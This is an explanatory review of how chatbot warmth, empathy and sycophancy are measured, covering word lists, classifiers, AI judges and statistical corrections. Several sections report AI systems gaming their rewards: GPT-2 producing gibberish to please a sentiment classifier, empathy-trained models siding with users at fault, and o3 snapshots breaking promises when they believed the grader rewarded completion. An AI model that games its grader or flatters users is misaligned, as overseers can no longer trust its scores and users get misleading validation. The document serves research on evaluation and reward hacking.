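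Vennemeyer and colleagues found a similar separation inside models. They identified patterns of internal activity that went with sycophantic agreement, correct agreement and praise, then strengthened or weakened each one. Changing one behaviour this way had little effect on the others. Much of the evidence comes from questions about simple sums and facts, with praise that the researchers had added, so the behaviours may be less distinct in a long conversation about someone's marriage.

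Readers also distinguish these behaviours, though less sharply. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people rate conversations with chatbots across three studies. The ratings formed three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement. In the second study, the correlations between the groups ranged from .27 to .62, so chatbots that seem flattering often also seem to agree too readily. Researchers who want ratings of deference should ask raters directly whether the chatbot questioned the user's assumptions, as this scale does.

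### Counting "You're absolutely right"

Some users judge a model's deference by how often it repeats a stock phrase. *Claude says "You're absolutely right!" about everything* describes a bug report about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which had used the phrase in reply to "Yes please," although the user had made no claim. Counting the phrase would correctly identify an irritating habit, but in this case the model hadn't given up any position.

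The same words can also come before a correction. In its labelling instructions, *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) does not count polite openings such as "I understand why you might think that" as sycophancy if the model goes on to correct the user. It often does count "You are right" followed by an explanation of why the user is wrong, because the explicit agreement is misleading. A phrase counter can't apply this rule, because the rule depends on the rest of the reply.

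Larger tests can have related problems. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) uses keyword and pattern matching to sort replies to 4,950 opinion prompts into agreement, disagreement and partial agreement. It counts agreement as sycophancy whether or not the opinion is accurate, so a model can get a high sycophancy score by endorsing sensible views.

In the invented example below, users object to 100 answers from each of two models. The users are right 60 times and wrong 40 times.

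| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees when the user is right | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Agrees when the user is wrong | 5 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Replies with "You're absolutely right" | 55 | 5 |

Model A uses the phrase eleven times as often, mostly when the user is in fact right. Model B usually makes the requested change without comment, like the blunt reply about the lease, and gives in to six times as many mistaken objections. A simple measure of selectivity is the rate of agreement with correct objections minus the rate with wrong ones:

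- Model A: 100 − 12.5 = 87.5 percentage points
- Model B: 100 − 75 = 25 percentage points

Both models accept every correct objection, so a test containing only correct objections could not distinguish them. Sinha (2026) likewise found in *SycoBench-600* that a model willing to update its answers is not necessarily selective about when to do so.

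## What happens when the score becomes a target

A developer could train Model A never to write "You're absolutely right". The phrase count would fall from 55 to 0, but the model might accept just as many mistaken objections as before. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Selecting or training models on a text score favours the easiest way to raise it, and changing a few words is usually easier than changing how a model treats its users.

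### Three cheerful words

Suppose a 50-word reply explains how to appeal against a parking fine and contains one word, "glad", from a list of positive words. The table compares two ways of changing the reply.

| Reply | Words | Positive words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 1 | 2.0% |
| Adds "great", "wonderful" and "amazing" | 53 | 4 | 7.5% |
| Adds "When did the letter arrive, and have you paid anything yet?" | 61 | 1 | 1.6% |

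The three adjectives nearly quadruple the score without changing the advice. The question could save the user from missing a deadline, but it lowers the score. Training on this score would push the model towards adding the adjectives and slightly away from asking the question.

Choosing among finished models causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose ten versions of a model are equally warm, but differences in phrasing alone give their tone scores a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the ten scores will be about 1.5 points above the average, so a developer who releases the top-scoring version gains about 1.5 points without making the model any warmer.

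If the score correlates with warmth, selecting high-scoring versions of a model brings some real improvement. With a correlation of .5 and a linear relation, a version that scores two standard deviations above average should be about one standard deviation warmer than average. Training a model to raise its score can do worse, because it can produce text unlike any that researchers used to check the score.

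### Company reports written for machines

The best field evidence comes from finance, where investors use software to score the tone of company reports. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) examined American companies' annual reports from 1994 to 2008 and found that almost three-fourths of the words the general-purpose Harvard Dictionary counted as negative were not usually negative in finance. They published a list of negative words for financial text, which became a leading tool for scoring sentiment in industry and research.

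Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, used the list's publication in 2011 as a natural experiment. They estimated how often machines read each company's filings by counting downloads from internet addresses that fetched filings in batches. They compared scores on both the new list and the Harvard one, before and after 2011, between companies that could expect many machine readers and companies that could expect few.

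Companies that expected many machine readers began avoiding words on Loughran and McDonald's new list only after it was published. Their use of Harvard's negative words did not change in the same way. They also became more likely to avoid words on Loughran and McDonald's other published lists, such as those for uncertainty and litigation.

The Harvard comparison helps rule out the possibility that these companies had less bad news to report, because less bad news should have reduced negative words of both kinds. The control is imperfect because most of the Harvard words aren't negative in finance, so companies might not use them much less when the news is good. But that was equally true before 2011, so it doesn't easily explain the timing.

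In their summary, Cao and colleagues give an effect size for formatting. When expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, filings were 0.24 standard deviations easier for a machine to process. Other downloads had no meaningful relation with ease of processing. For negative words, the summary gives only the direction and timing of the change.

The version published in the *Review of Financial Studies* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) adds a second event, the 2018 release of the language model BERT. According to a summary from Cao's university, the relationship was stronger among companies that had more to gain from a better tone, such as those needing outside finance. This makes it more plausible that managers were responding deliberately, though the study infers their motives from their wording.

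The managers could improve their scores without lying by describing the same losses in words that weren't on the list. Similarly, a chatbot can improve its score by adding a few adjectives to the same advice.

### A sentiment classifier as the reward

Companies have to work out which words to avoid, but a model can learn this through reinforcement learning. The model writes many texts, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded texts more likely.

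Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had GPT-2 continue passages from books. In one experiment, the reward came from a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon product reviews. When nothing else constrained the model, it answered quite different passages with the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave such text an average score of 8.0 in log odds, which corresponds to a probability of being positive of:

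1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻⁸) = 99.97 percent

The classifier had been trained to sort real reviews, and no real review looked like the text the model wrote to get a high score. Its accuracy on real reviews was therefore not evidence of its accuracy on the model's text.

Ziegler and colleagues prevented the gibberish with a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

adjusted reward = classifier score − β × log (new probability ÷ original probability)

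The trained and original models each assign the text a probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose training has made a piece of gibberish a million times more probable. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so with β = 1, gibberish that scores 8 has an adjusted reward of −5.8, and the model would earn more by writing something ordinary.

With the penalty, the model wrote readable sentences, although some still sounded like reviews. It continued one character's remark about a story with "I love that story. You should read it again." A looser penalty allowed higher scores but made the text less natural.

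Even with the penalty, the classifier's scores didn't match people's judgments of what counts as positive. Another version of the model was trained on 5,000 comparisons in which people picked the most "positive and happy" continuation. Labelers preferred its output to the classifier-trained model's 77 percent of the time.

A coding error also showed that fluent text can still be unacceptable. The error reversed the sign of the reward but left the model writing natural language, and the model learned to produce sexually explicit text, which the labelers had been told to rate very low. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

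Human judgement can become a target too. When Ziegler and colleagues trained models on people's choices between summaries, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labelers preferred these summaries of news articles to human-written ones 84 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that labelers mainly checked for copying because it was quick, and that the models learned to pass that check.

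Sentiment classifiers remained useful for testing training methods. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) used one as the "ground-truth" reward in an experiment with film reviews. This is reasonable for comparing how well two methods raise a known score, but a high score is not evidence that the classifier measures sentiment correctly.

### An empathy classifier as the reward

In *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* (2021), Sharma and colleagues trained a program called PARTNER to make peer supporters' messages more empathic. The main reward was the rise in a classifier's empathy score, which runs from 0 to 6. The classifier was about 80 percent accurate.

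Sharma and colleagues foresaw that a program could raise this score by turning every message into "That must have been really hard for you", so they also rewarded fluency, sentences that fit together, and being specific to the other person's post.

PARTNER raised the empathy score by 1.64 points on average, compared with 0.75 before reinforcement learning. Its output became somewhat less varied, with distinct word pairs falling from 42 to 38 percent of total words. MIME, an older dialogue program in the comparison, raised the score by 1.21 points, although its distinct word pairs were only 2 percent of total words. It once replied "That is a good thing to do" to someone afraid of losing their only two friends.

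The benefit of the extra rewards is less clear. Removing the reward for coherence or for specificity lowered the gain in empathy by only 0.03 points and hardly affected the other automatic measures. Six graduate students in clinical psychology preferred the full version for empathy about 55 percent of the time. Sharma and colleagues didn't test a version without the fluency reward, so their results can't show whether that reward prevented gibberish like GPT-2's.

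The students also compared PARTNER's rewrites with those of human experts, and preferred the experts' versions 80 to 90 percent of the time. This comparison gives a better idea of the remaining gap than the score, because PARTNER was trained on the same classifier that measured its progress.

### Newer models trained for empathy

Recent projects have replaced the simple classifier with more elaborate judges. *Empathy-R1* (2025) trains a reward model on pairs of questions and empathic answers. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to simulate a user with a persona and a hidden intention. The simulated user updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 after each reply, and the final score is the reward.

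Training raised the score of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 13.3 to 79.2 on an emotional-support benchmark, close to the scores of much larger models. But the training and the benchmark use the same kind of simulated user, run by default on the same language model, so part of the gain could come from learning what raises scores with this particular simulator.

Another result supports that possibility. Versions that didn't have to reason before replying tended to settle on safe, generic lines such as "I'm here for you", yet they still scored 61.7 and 68.3, depending on the training method. The versions that reasoned first scored 79.2 and 72.0, so specific empathy did score higher, but a model could get most of the points with much less of it. Wang and colleagues argue that their score resists gaming because it follows explicit reasoning steps. Those steps make the score easier to inspect,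 but a model can still learn which replies raise it.

Shi and colleagues trained the same base model with a different empathy reward. The model's score on CounselBench, a test of counselling replies, rose from 3.59 to 3.92, but the training did not correct its sycophancy.

To look for harm that existing tests might miss, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) measured how often models endorse people who describe a conflict in which they were at fault. Empathy training raised that rate by 6 to 25 percentage points, while ELEPHANT's validation score for the same replies changed by between −8.4 and +1.8 points. Most warm replies that clearly stated the person was at fault still counted as validating, so the score couldn't distinguish comforting someone from taking their side.

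The effect was smaller in models that other teams had released. One RLVER model endorsed people at fault 3.1 or 5.6 points more often than its base model, depending on the AI judge. MINT-4B, also trained for empathy, changed by −0.4 points with one judge and +2.6 with the other. The researchers had predicted before the test that both models would show the effect, and that prediction failed. The released models also differ from their base models in training data and method, so the empathy reward may not be the only cause.

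### When users vote for a cheerful tone

Developers can influence a model's tone without using a tone score. On Chatbot Arena, people compare replies from two models and vote for the better one, and their votes determine a public ranking. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang found in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that rankings changed after they accounted for length and formatting. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) later added emojis and tone to the factors accounted for.

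A Gemini model labelled each chatbot's tone on a five-step scale, with instructions to ignore the user's messages. The table shows how often replies with a very positive tone won.

| Opponent's tone | Wins for "very positive" |
|---|---|
| Positive | 55% |
| Neutral | 64% |
| Negative | 78% |
| Very negative | 57% |

These figures probably overstate the effect of tone itself. When LMArena ran a regression on emojis and tone alone, a very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.042, which fell to 0.029 when length and formatting were added. Length had a coefficient of 0.238, and emojis had almost no effect. After all these adjustments, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

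Correctness may explain some of the rest. LMArena's example of a negative tone is an answer to a riddle about how many sisters Sally has. The answer includes a complaint that the user needn't have said Sally is a girl, and it gives the number of sisters as seven when the right answer is one. A voter could reject that reply without minding its tone. LMArena acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that cheerful replies may also be better ones.

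Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time. In the current version of its post, Arena suggests that some users ask for insults ("Roast me") and reward chatbots that comply.

Votes for enthusiastic replies may be compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that people preferred replies with lower SocioT Warmth, because enthusiasm isn't the same as sounding like a friend and the two analyses used different measures and data. Training on votes may therefore increase a model's use of exclamation marks without making it warmer.

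### Learning what the grader wants

GPT-2 could learn to produce high-scoring text without any concept of a classifier, because training made that text more likely. A more capable model might work out what its grader rewards and aim for it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this.

A model that pleases its grader and one that does what its developers want look identical as long as the two agree. The researchers therefore made them disagree:

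1. They took two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one on invented documents that described the grader as rewarding task completion and OpenAI's leadership as preferring honesty.
3. They trained the other on documents that described the reverse.
4. They gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

The models were snapshots from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, without safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

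| Snapshot | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Because the two copies differed only in the documents, this is good evidence that beliefs about the grader caused the behaviour. Across 14 coding tests, snapshots also tended to side more with the grader as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied.

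Højmark and colleagues tested coding style and honesty, not warmth, and the model snapshots they used were not the version of o3 that OpenAI released. Their experiment still makes it plausible that a model could learn to write warmly because it predicts that its grader scores warmth. Its tone might then change in settings where it predicts no grading, or grading by different criteria.

### Gaming, training pressure and drift

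A tone score can rise without any gain in care for three different reasons, and the evidence for each varies.

| Cause | Where researchers have seen it | Word-list scores of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate gaming: a person or model chooses words because of the scorer | Company filings; o3 snapshots in coding tasks | Inferred |
| Training pressure: training makes rewarded wording more common | Sentiment and empathy classifiers used as rewards | Inferred |
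| Drift: style changes as a side effect of something else | Differences between versions of a model | Observed, but usually with unclear causes |

None of these experiments used LIWC or another word list as the reward for a chatbot. There is still strong reason to expect that training on a word-list score would lead a chatbot to exploit it, because a list is easier to satisfy than a classifier. GPT-2 had to produce odd strings that a trained network misjudged, whereas a word counter counts "wonderful" wherever it appears. Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth training raised SocioT scores without using them as a reward.

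There is less reason to suspect developers of deliberately gaming LIWC scores, because few have a motive. Investors, for example, do not trade on a chatbot's Emotional Tone score. More developers could have a motive if buyers or regulators began to ask for such scores.

LIWC scores can drift even when no one is trying to raise them. Modifying a model changes its scores enough that they can help detect the modification, and a new system prompt or a preference for shorter answers could move them. A developer who sees tone rise by five points between versions should therefore check for such changes before concluding that the model has become warmer or that someone has gamed the score.

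### Defences

The finance study offers some support for keeping a word list secret, since companies avoided the new list's words only after its publication. But secrecy protects much less against someone who can run the scorer, because they can add one word at a time to a neutral text and record which additions change the score. Training can find such words automatically. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, 20,000 to 60,000 answers about which text the classifier scored highest were enough to train a model nearly as well as direct access to its scores. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the list's words make sense.

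Using several measures at once makes cheap tricks harder, but the way a developer combines them matters. *Echo-N1* (2025) adds a reward for empathy to a reward for human-like conversation, so a high value for one can make up for a low value for the other. *PERM* (2026) instead combines three empathy scores with a harmonic mean, which gives most weight to the lowest. One score covers understanding of the user's feelings, another how well the reply communicates it, and the third whether the user would feel understood. For scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1:

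ordinary mean = (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 3 = 0.63

harmonic mean = 3 ÷ (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.1) = 0.25

*PERM* also penalises low-quality or padded replies. A model trained this way can't earn much by sounding caring if it has misunderstood the user.

The combined score still covers only what its parts measure. Shi and colleagues used the PERM recipe in the training run that left sycophancy uncorrected, and none of its three scores measures whether the user is right. The same language model produced all three scores in that run, so an error in its judgement could affect them all. Word lists that share entries have the same weakness.

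The most useful precaution is to keep at least one measure out of training. If the training score rises and the separate measure doesn't, the training score may no longer reflect the trait it was meant to measure. RLVER's results would be more convincing if the model were tested with a different simulator or real users. Developers also have to avoid using the separate measure to choose which version to release, since picking the best of ten versions by its score makes it a target too. Developers who check it often will need to replace it occasionally.

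A score that models were not trained on can still measure the wrong thing. The models in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* had not been trained on ELEPHANT's validation score, and it barely changed as they increasingly sided with people who were at fault. To measure that behaviour, a developer needs to count how often the model tells users they are in the wrong, using a held-out set of conflicts in which they are.

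## AI judges, trained raters and small validation samples

Researchers increasingly use AI judges instead of people to read each reply and count how often a model tells users they are in the wrong, and to rate warmth and empathy directly. AI judges match human ratings much better than word lists do, but they have their own biases, and developers need human ratings to measure those biases.

### GPT compared with word lists

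*GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis* (Rathje, Mirea and colleagues, 2024) tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT against human annotators on nearly 48,000 texts in 12 languages. It included dictionaries in only one of these tests, on 213 English news headlines that people had rated for sentiment and four emotions. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at .66 to .75. Scores from LIWC and a similar emotion dictionary correlated at .22 to .30, even with an added rule for negation.

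Rathje and colleagues point out that LIWC's developers validated it against people's behaviour and self-reports, and did not necessarily design it to match annotators' ratings. That validation doesn't show whether LIWC can measure how warm a chatbot sounds to readers.

GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the sentiment of tweets more accurately than the newer GPT-4, which tended to label neutral tweets as positive or negative.

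### Experts, crowd workers and AI judges

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) tested AI judges of empathy in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. They used 50 text conversations from each of four datasets, 200 in total, in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Each dataset had its own framework, or set of rating questions, with 21 questions across the four. Three experts (all co-authors), crowd workers and three language models answered the questions.

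The three models gave similar ratings, so the main results use only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows each framework's weighted kappa, averaged over the published figures for each question. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Framework | Experts with each other | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | .43 | .28 | .35 |
| EPITOME | .53 | .66 | .53 |
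| Perceived Empathy | .62 | .62 | .23 |
| Lend an Ear | .57 | .60 | .29 |

Across all 21 questions, the experts' median agreement was .58 with each other, .60 with Gemini and .33 with the crowd. Gemini seems to match the experts better than they matched each other, but the comparison favours it. Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini with the middle of the three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's rating. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, a fourth expert would agree with the average of the other three at about:

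.58 × √3 ÷ √(1 + 2 × .58) = .68

Gemini was therefore probably somewhat less reliable than another expert would have been. Its prompt also included an explanation of the researchers' view of empathic communication and three examples with expert scores, neither of which the crowd received.

Agreement varied a lot between questions:

| Question | Experts with each other | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowd |
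|---|---|---|---|
| Gives practical advice | .77 | .74 | .34 |
| Encourages the person to say more | .69 | .86 | .43 |
| Demonstrates understanding | .43 | .59 | .14 |
| Dismisses the person's emotions | .49 | .17 | .12 |
| Is fluent | .28 | .27 | .35 |

Agreement was high for behaviour that is easy to see in the text, such as asking a question. Agreement on fluency was low in every group, perhaps because most of the replies were easy to read and differed little. Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, says in Kellogg Insight's *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026) that "LLMs as a judge are only as reliable as the framework is". The question about dismissing emotions, which a developer would need to catch hurtful replies, is an exception, because the experts agreed moderately on it but Gemini did little better than chance.

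Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. One crowd worker agreed, but another thought it validated the person's emotions.

Experts are not always the best raters for developers to use. On six questions, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies, and they agreed more with the crowd (.33) than with the experts (.11). Kumar and colleagues warn that the support seekers and the crowd may have agreed simply because both rated generously. Still, for claims that users feel understood, people like those users are better raters than communication professors.

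People wrote all the supportive replies in the study, so its agreement figures may not hold for chatbot replies, which are more alike and contain most of the phrases a judge might look for.

### Therapists' empathy, one dimension at a time

In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini score therapists' remarks in transcripts of real sessions. Three trained students rated 50 remarks for each dimension of empathy to check the model's scores. The table gives intraclass correlations, another measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect.

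| Dimension | Students with each other | AI and students |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction (warmth, concern) | .63 | .60 |
| Interpretation (showing understanding) | .76 | .75 |
| Exploration (asking about feelings) | .83 | .73 |
| Reflection (restating what the client said) | .65 | .66 |

The students' figures are reliabilities for the average of three raters' scores. By a standard conversion, .63 for three raters corresponds to about .37 for a single rater. Emotional reaction, the dimension closest to warmth, had the lowest agreement in both columns.

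Chen and colleagues' students agreed well on interpretation, but two of the three pairs of experts in Kumar and colleagues' study had agreement below .30 on it, even though both studies took the dimension from the same framework. The students had practised and discussed examples together before rating. A question that seems too vague to rate may therefore only need better-trained raters.

Chen and colleagues also tried five other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Overall agreement with the human raters ranged only from .71 to .80, although the models' prices differed about tenfold. The choice of model mattered more for particular emotions. GPT-4o-mini's agreement was below .50 for fear, anxiety and depression in clients' remarks, so the researchers switched to Gemini 3.5 Flash for emotions, and its agreement averaged .74. They used the same human ratings to choose Gemini and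 to measure its agreement, so .74 is probably a little too high.

### The case against AI judges

An AI judge can agree well with people on average and still lead to the wrong conclusion. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and various prompts, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time, most often by missing a real difference. A researcher could have reversed the direction of a real effect in 68.3 percent of cases by choosing a convenient model and prompt. Careful prompting gave little protection. A developer who tries several prompts for the judge and reports only the one that ranks their new model first could therefore publish a false result.

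*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) shows how sample verdicts in a prompt can bias an AI judge. The judge had to accept or reject answers to questions about videos. When most of the samples were acceptances, it accepted far more answers, which inflated accuracy by 26.8 points on one test. An equal surplus of rejections had no comparable effect. The experiment used only one judge, and nobody has tested whether the same happens with rating scales.

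Model updates can also change an AI judge's ratings. Rathje and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo twice, a day apart, and the two sets of ratings agreed almost perfectly (.93 to .99). They cite other work that found lower reliability when the runs were several months apart.

Arawjo (2026) notes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that AI judges also tend to prefer replies that are long, confident or their own. These preferences are a particular problem when a judge compares chatbots with people, because the chatbots may write much like the judge. This may partly explain why GPT-4o rated chatbot replies highly in Bergner and colleagues' study. Groh says in Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* that chatbots can validate people too much and still need to learn appropriate confrontation from experts. AI judges may share this weakness,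 and so could give overly validating replies top marks.

High agreement with human raters doesn't rule out these errors. Arawjo shows this with 860 student essays on four topics, using the average score from six AI judges. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the judges' agreement with trained raters was .66, which researchers usually call "substantial". The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (*p* = .0002), but the trained raters' scores for all 860 essays did not (*p* = .47). The judges rated essays on one topic 0.15 points too high and those on another 0.06 points too low. If the topics had been four chatbots, a developer relying on the AI judges would have reported a difference that the trained raters' scores did not support.

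In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, the risk of such false findings was highest when agreement was between .80 and .90. This is probably because a more consistent judge adds less noise to mask its bias, so even a small bias becomes statistically significant. Word counters are perfectly consistent, so they carry the same risk.

### What dictionaries still do better

A developer who keeps a copy of a dictionary and its software will get the same score for the same text in ten years. If an AI judge runs on another company's servers, that company may change or withdraw it. Word counts are also cheaper, and a developer can run them without sending private conversations to anyone.

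Dictionaries also make it easy to see why a score changed. If the positive emotion score rises by two points between versions of a chatbot, the developer can list the matching words and may find that "great" accounts for most of the increase. An AI judge can explain its rating, but the explanation may not describe what produced it. Rathje and colleagues accept that researchers may still prefer dictionaries for this reason. The advantage is much smaller for LIWC's proprietary summary variables.

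### A validation procedure

The procedure below can test a word count, a classifier or an AI judge. Arawjo's guidelines supply several of the details.

1. State the claim, for example "users in distress find Model A warmer than Model B".
2. Draw a random sample of replies from every model in the comparison, preferably replies to the same messages. Arawjo recommends at least 30 per model.
3. Use different replies for any adjustments to the word list or the judge's prompt.
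4. Have several people rate the replies. Show them the user's message, but hide the model's name and the score.
5. Report how well the raters agree with each other.
6. Correlate the score with the ratings within each model, and also across the models' averages.
7. Check whether the correlation remains after accounting for length and topic.
8. Repeat the test on models and messages that played no part in the earlier steps.

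Raters who compare pairs of replies should be able to call a tie. Luo and colleagues suggest that forcing a choice between two equally empathetic replies may make an AI judge and human raters seem to disagree more than they do.

The sixth step keeps large differences between models from inflating the correlation, but thirty replies are too few to measure it precisely. If the true correlation within a model is .50, samples of 30 will usually give a correlation between .17 and .73. A developer who wants to rely on the correlation, and not just detect a large bias, needs a few hundred ratings.

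Length needs a separate check because a judge can agree well with human ratings and still be biased towards long replies. In a synthetic example by Arawjo, a new instruction makes an assistant's writing shorter and improves it by 1.5 points on a 25-point scale. Scores from a judge that favours length show no improvement, although the judge's agreement with human ratings is .83.

### Correcting a cheap score

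The same human ratings can also correct a biased score:

corrected mean = mean score on all replies + mean of (human rating − score) on the rated sample

The second term estimates how far the score is from human ratings on average, and adding it removes that error. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) built a general method on this idea, which survey statisticians already knew as the difference estimator. The method makes no assumptions about how the score works or why it goes wrong. For yes-or-no verdicts, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the corrected estimate is right on average at any sample size.

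The rated replies must be a random sample, and the score and the ratings must be on the same scale. Researchers therefore need to convert LIWC percentages to the rating scale first, for instance with a linear regression that predicts ratings from percentages, fitted to a separate set of rated replies.

Suppose a developer scores 5,000 replies from each of two models for warmth on a 1-to-7 scale, and has people rate a random 100 from each.

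| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, all 5,000 replies | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Mean score, 100 rated replies | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Mean human rating, same 100 replies | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Human rating minus score | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Corrected mean | 4.7 | 5.1 |

A leads by 0.4 points before the correction, and B leads by 0.4 after it. Each model needs its own correction, because if the developer had pooled the 200 ratings and applied the average error of −0.3 to both models, A would still have led by 0.4.

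The uncertainty comes mostly from the small rated sample. Suppose that, within each model, the differences between rating and score have a standard deviation of 0.9 and the scores have one of 1.0. The standard error of each corrected mean is then:

√(0.9² ÷ 100 + 1.0² ÷ 5,000) = 0.091

The standard error of the difference between the two models is √2 × 0.091 = 0.129. The 95 percent confidence interval is 0.4 ± 1.96 × 0.129, so B's lead is between about 0.15 and 0.65 points.

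The human ratings alone give B a lead of 0.2. If their standard deviation is 1.2, the interval runs from −0.13 to 0.53, so the ratings don't establish which model is warmer. The automated score helps because it shows that the 100 replies from A happened to be slightly warmer than A's usual replies, and those from B slightly cooler.

This works only because the score in the example is fairly good, with a correlation of about .68 with the ratings. With a correlation of .28, the average for the dictionaries in Rathje and colleagues' test, the margin of error would be 0.37 points, compared with 0.33 for the human ratings alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the score less weight when it predicts the ratings poorly. Arawjo gives a formula for how many human ratings the combined data are then worth:

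effective ratings = *n* ÷ [1 − *r*² × (1 − *n* ÷ *N*)]

Here *n* is the number of rated replies, *N* is the total number of replies and *r* is the correlation between score and ratings. With 100 ratings and 5,000 replies, a dictionary with *r* = .28 raises the effective number of ratings to only 108, while GPT-4's average correlation of .69 raises it to 187. Arawjo advises aiming for an *r*² of at least .4 and considers a judge below .2 too poor to use. The dictionaries' *r*² was .08, so a developer with ratings like these could leave the dictionary out with almost no loss of precision.

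*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) introduces design-based supervised learning, which extends the correction to samples in which some replies are more likely than others to get a human rating. A developer might have people rate one in five replies to users in distress and one in fifty of the rest. The method divides each rated reply's error by its chance of selection, so an error counts five times in the first group and fifty times in the second. The developer must know those chances, and none can be zero. When every reply has the same chance and the score itself serves as the prediction, the method gives the same corrected mean as the formula above.

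Egami and colleagues also found in simulations that, without a correction, a 95 percent confidence interval contained the true value only 40 percent of the time, even when 90 percent of the automatic labels were right.

Baumann and colleagues found that corrections brought false positives down to the expected rate but increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Some increase is unavoidable because a valid interval based on 100 ratings is wider than a misleading one based on 5,000 scores. A developer who needs to detect small differences in warmth has to pay for more ratings.

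The correction also applies only to averages for the models and kinds of message in the sample. It doesn't show which of A's replies were scored wrongly. If the developer retrains A, the error of −0.7 may change, so the new version needs its own ratings. At a minute per reply, one person can rate 30 replies in half an hour.
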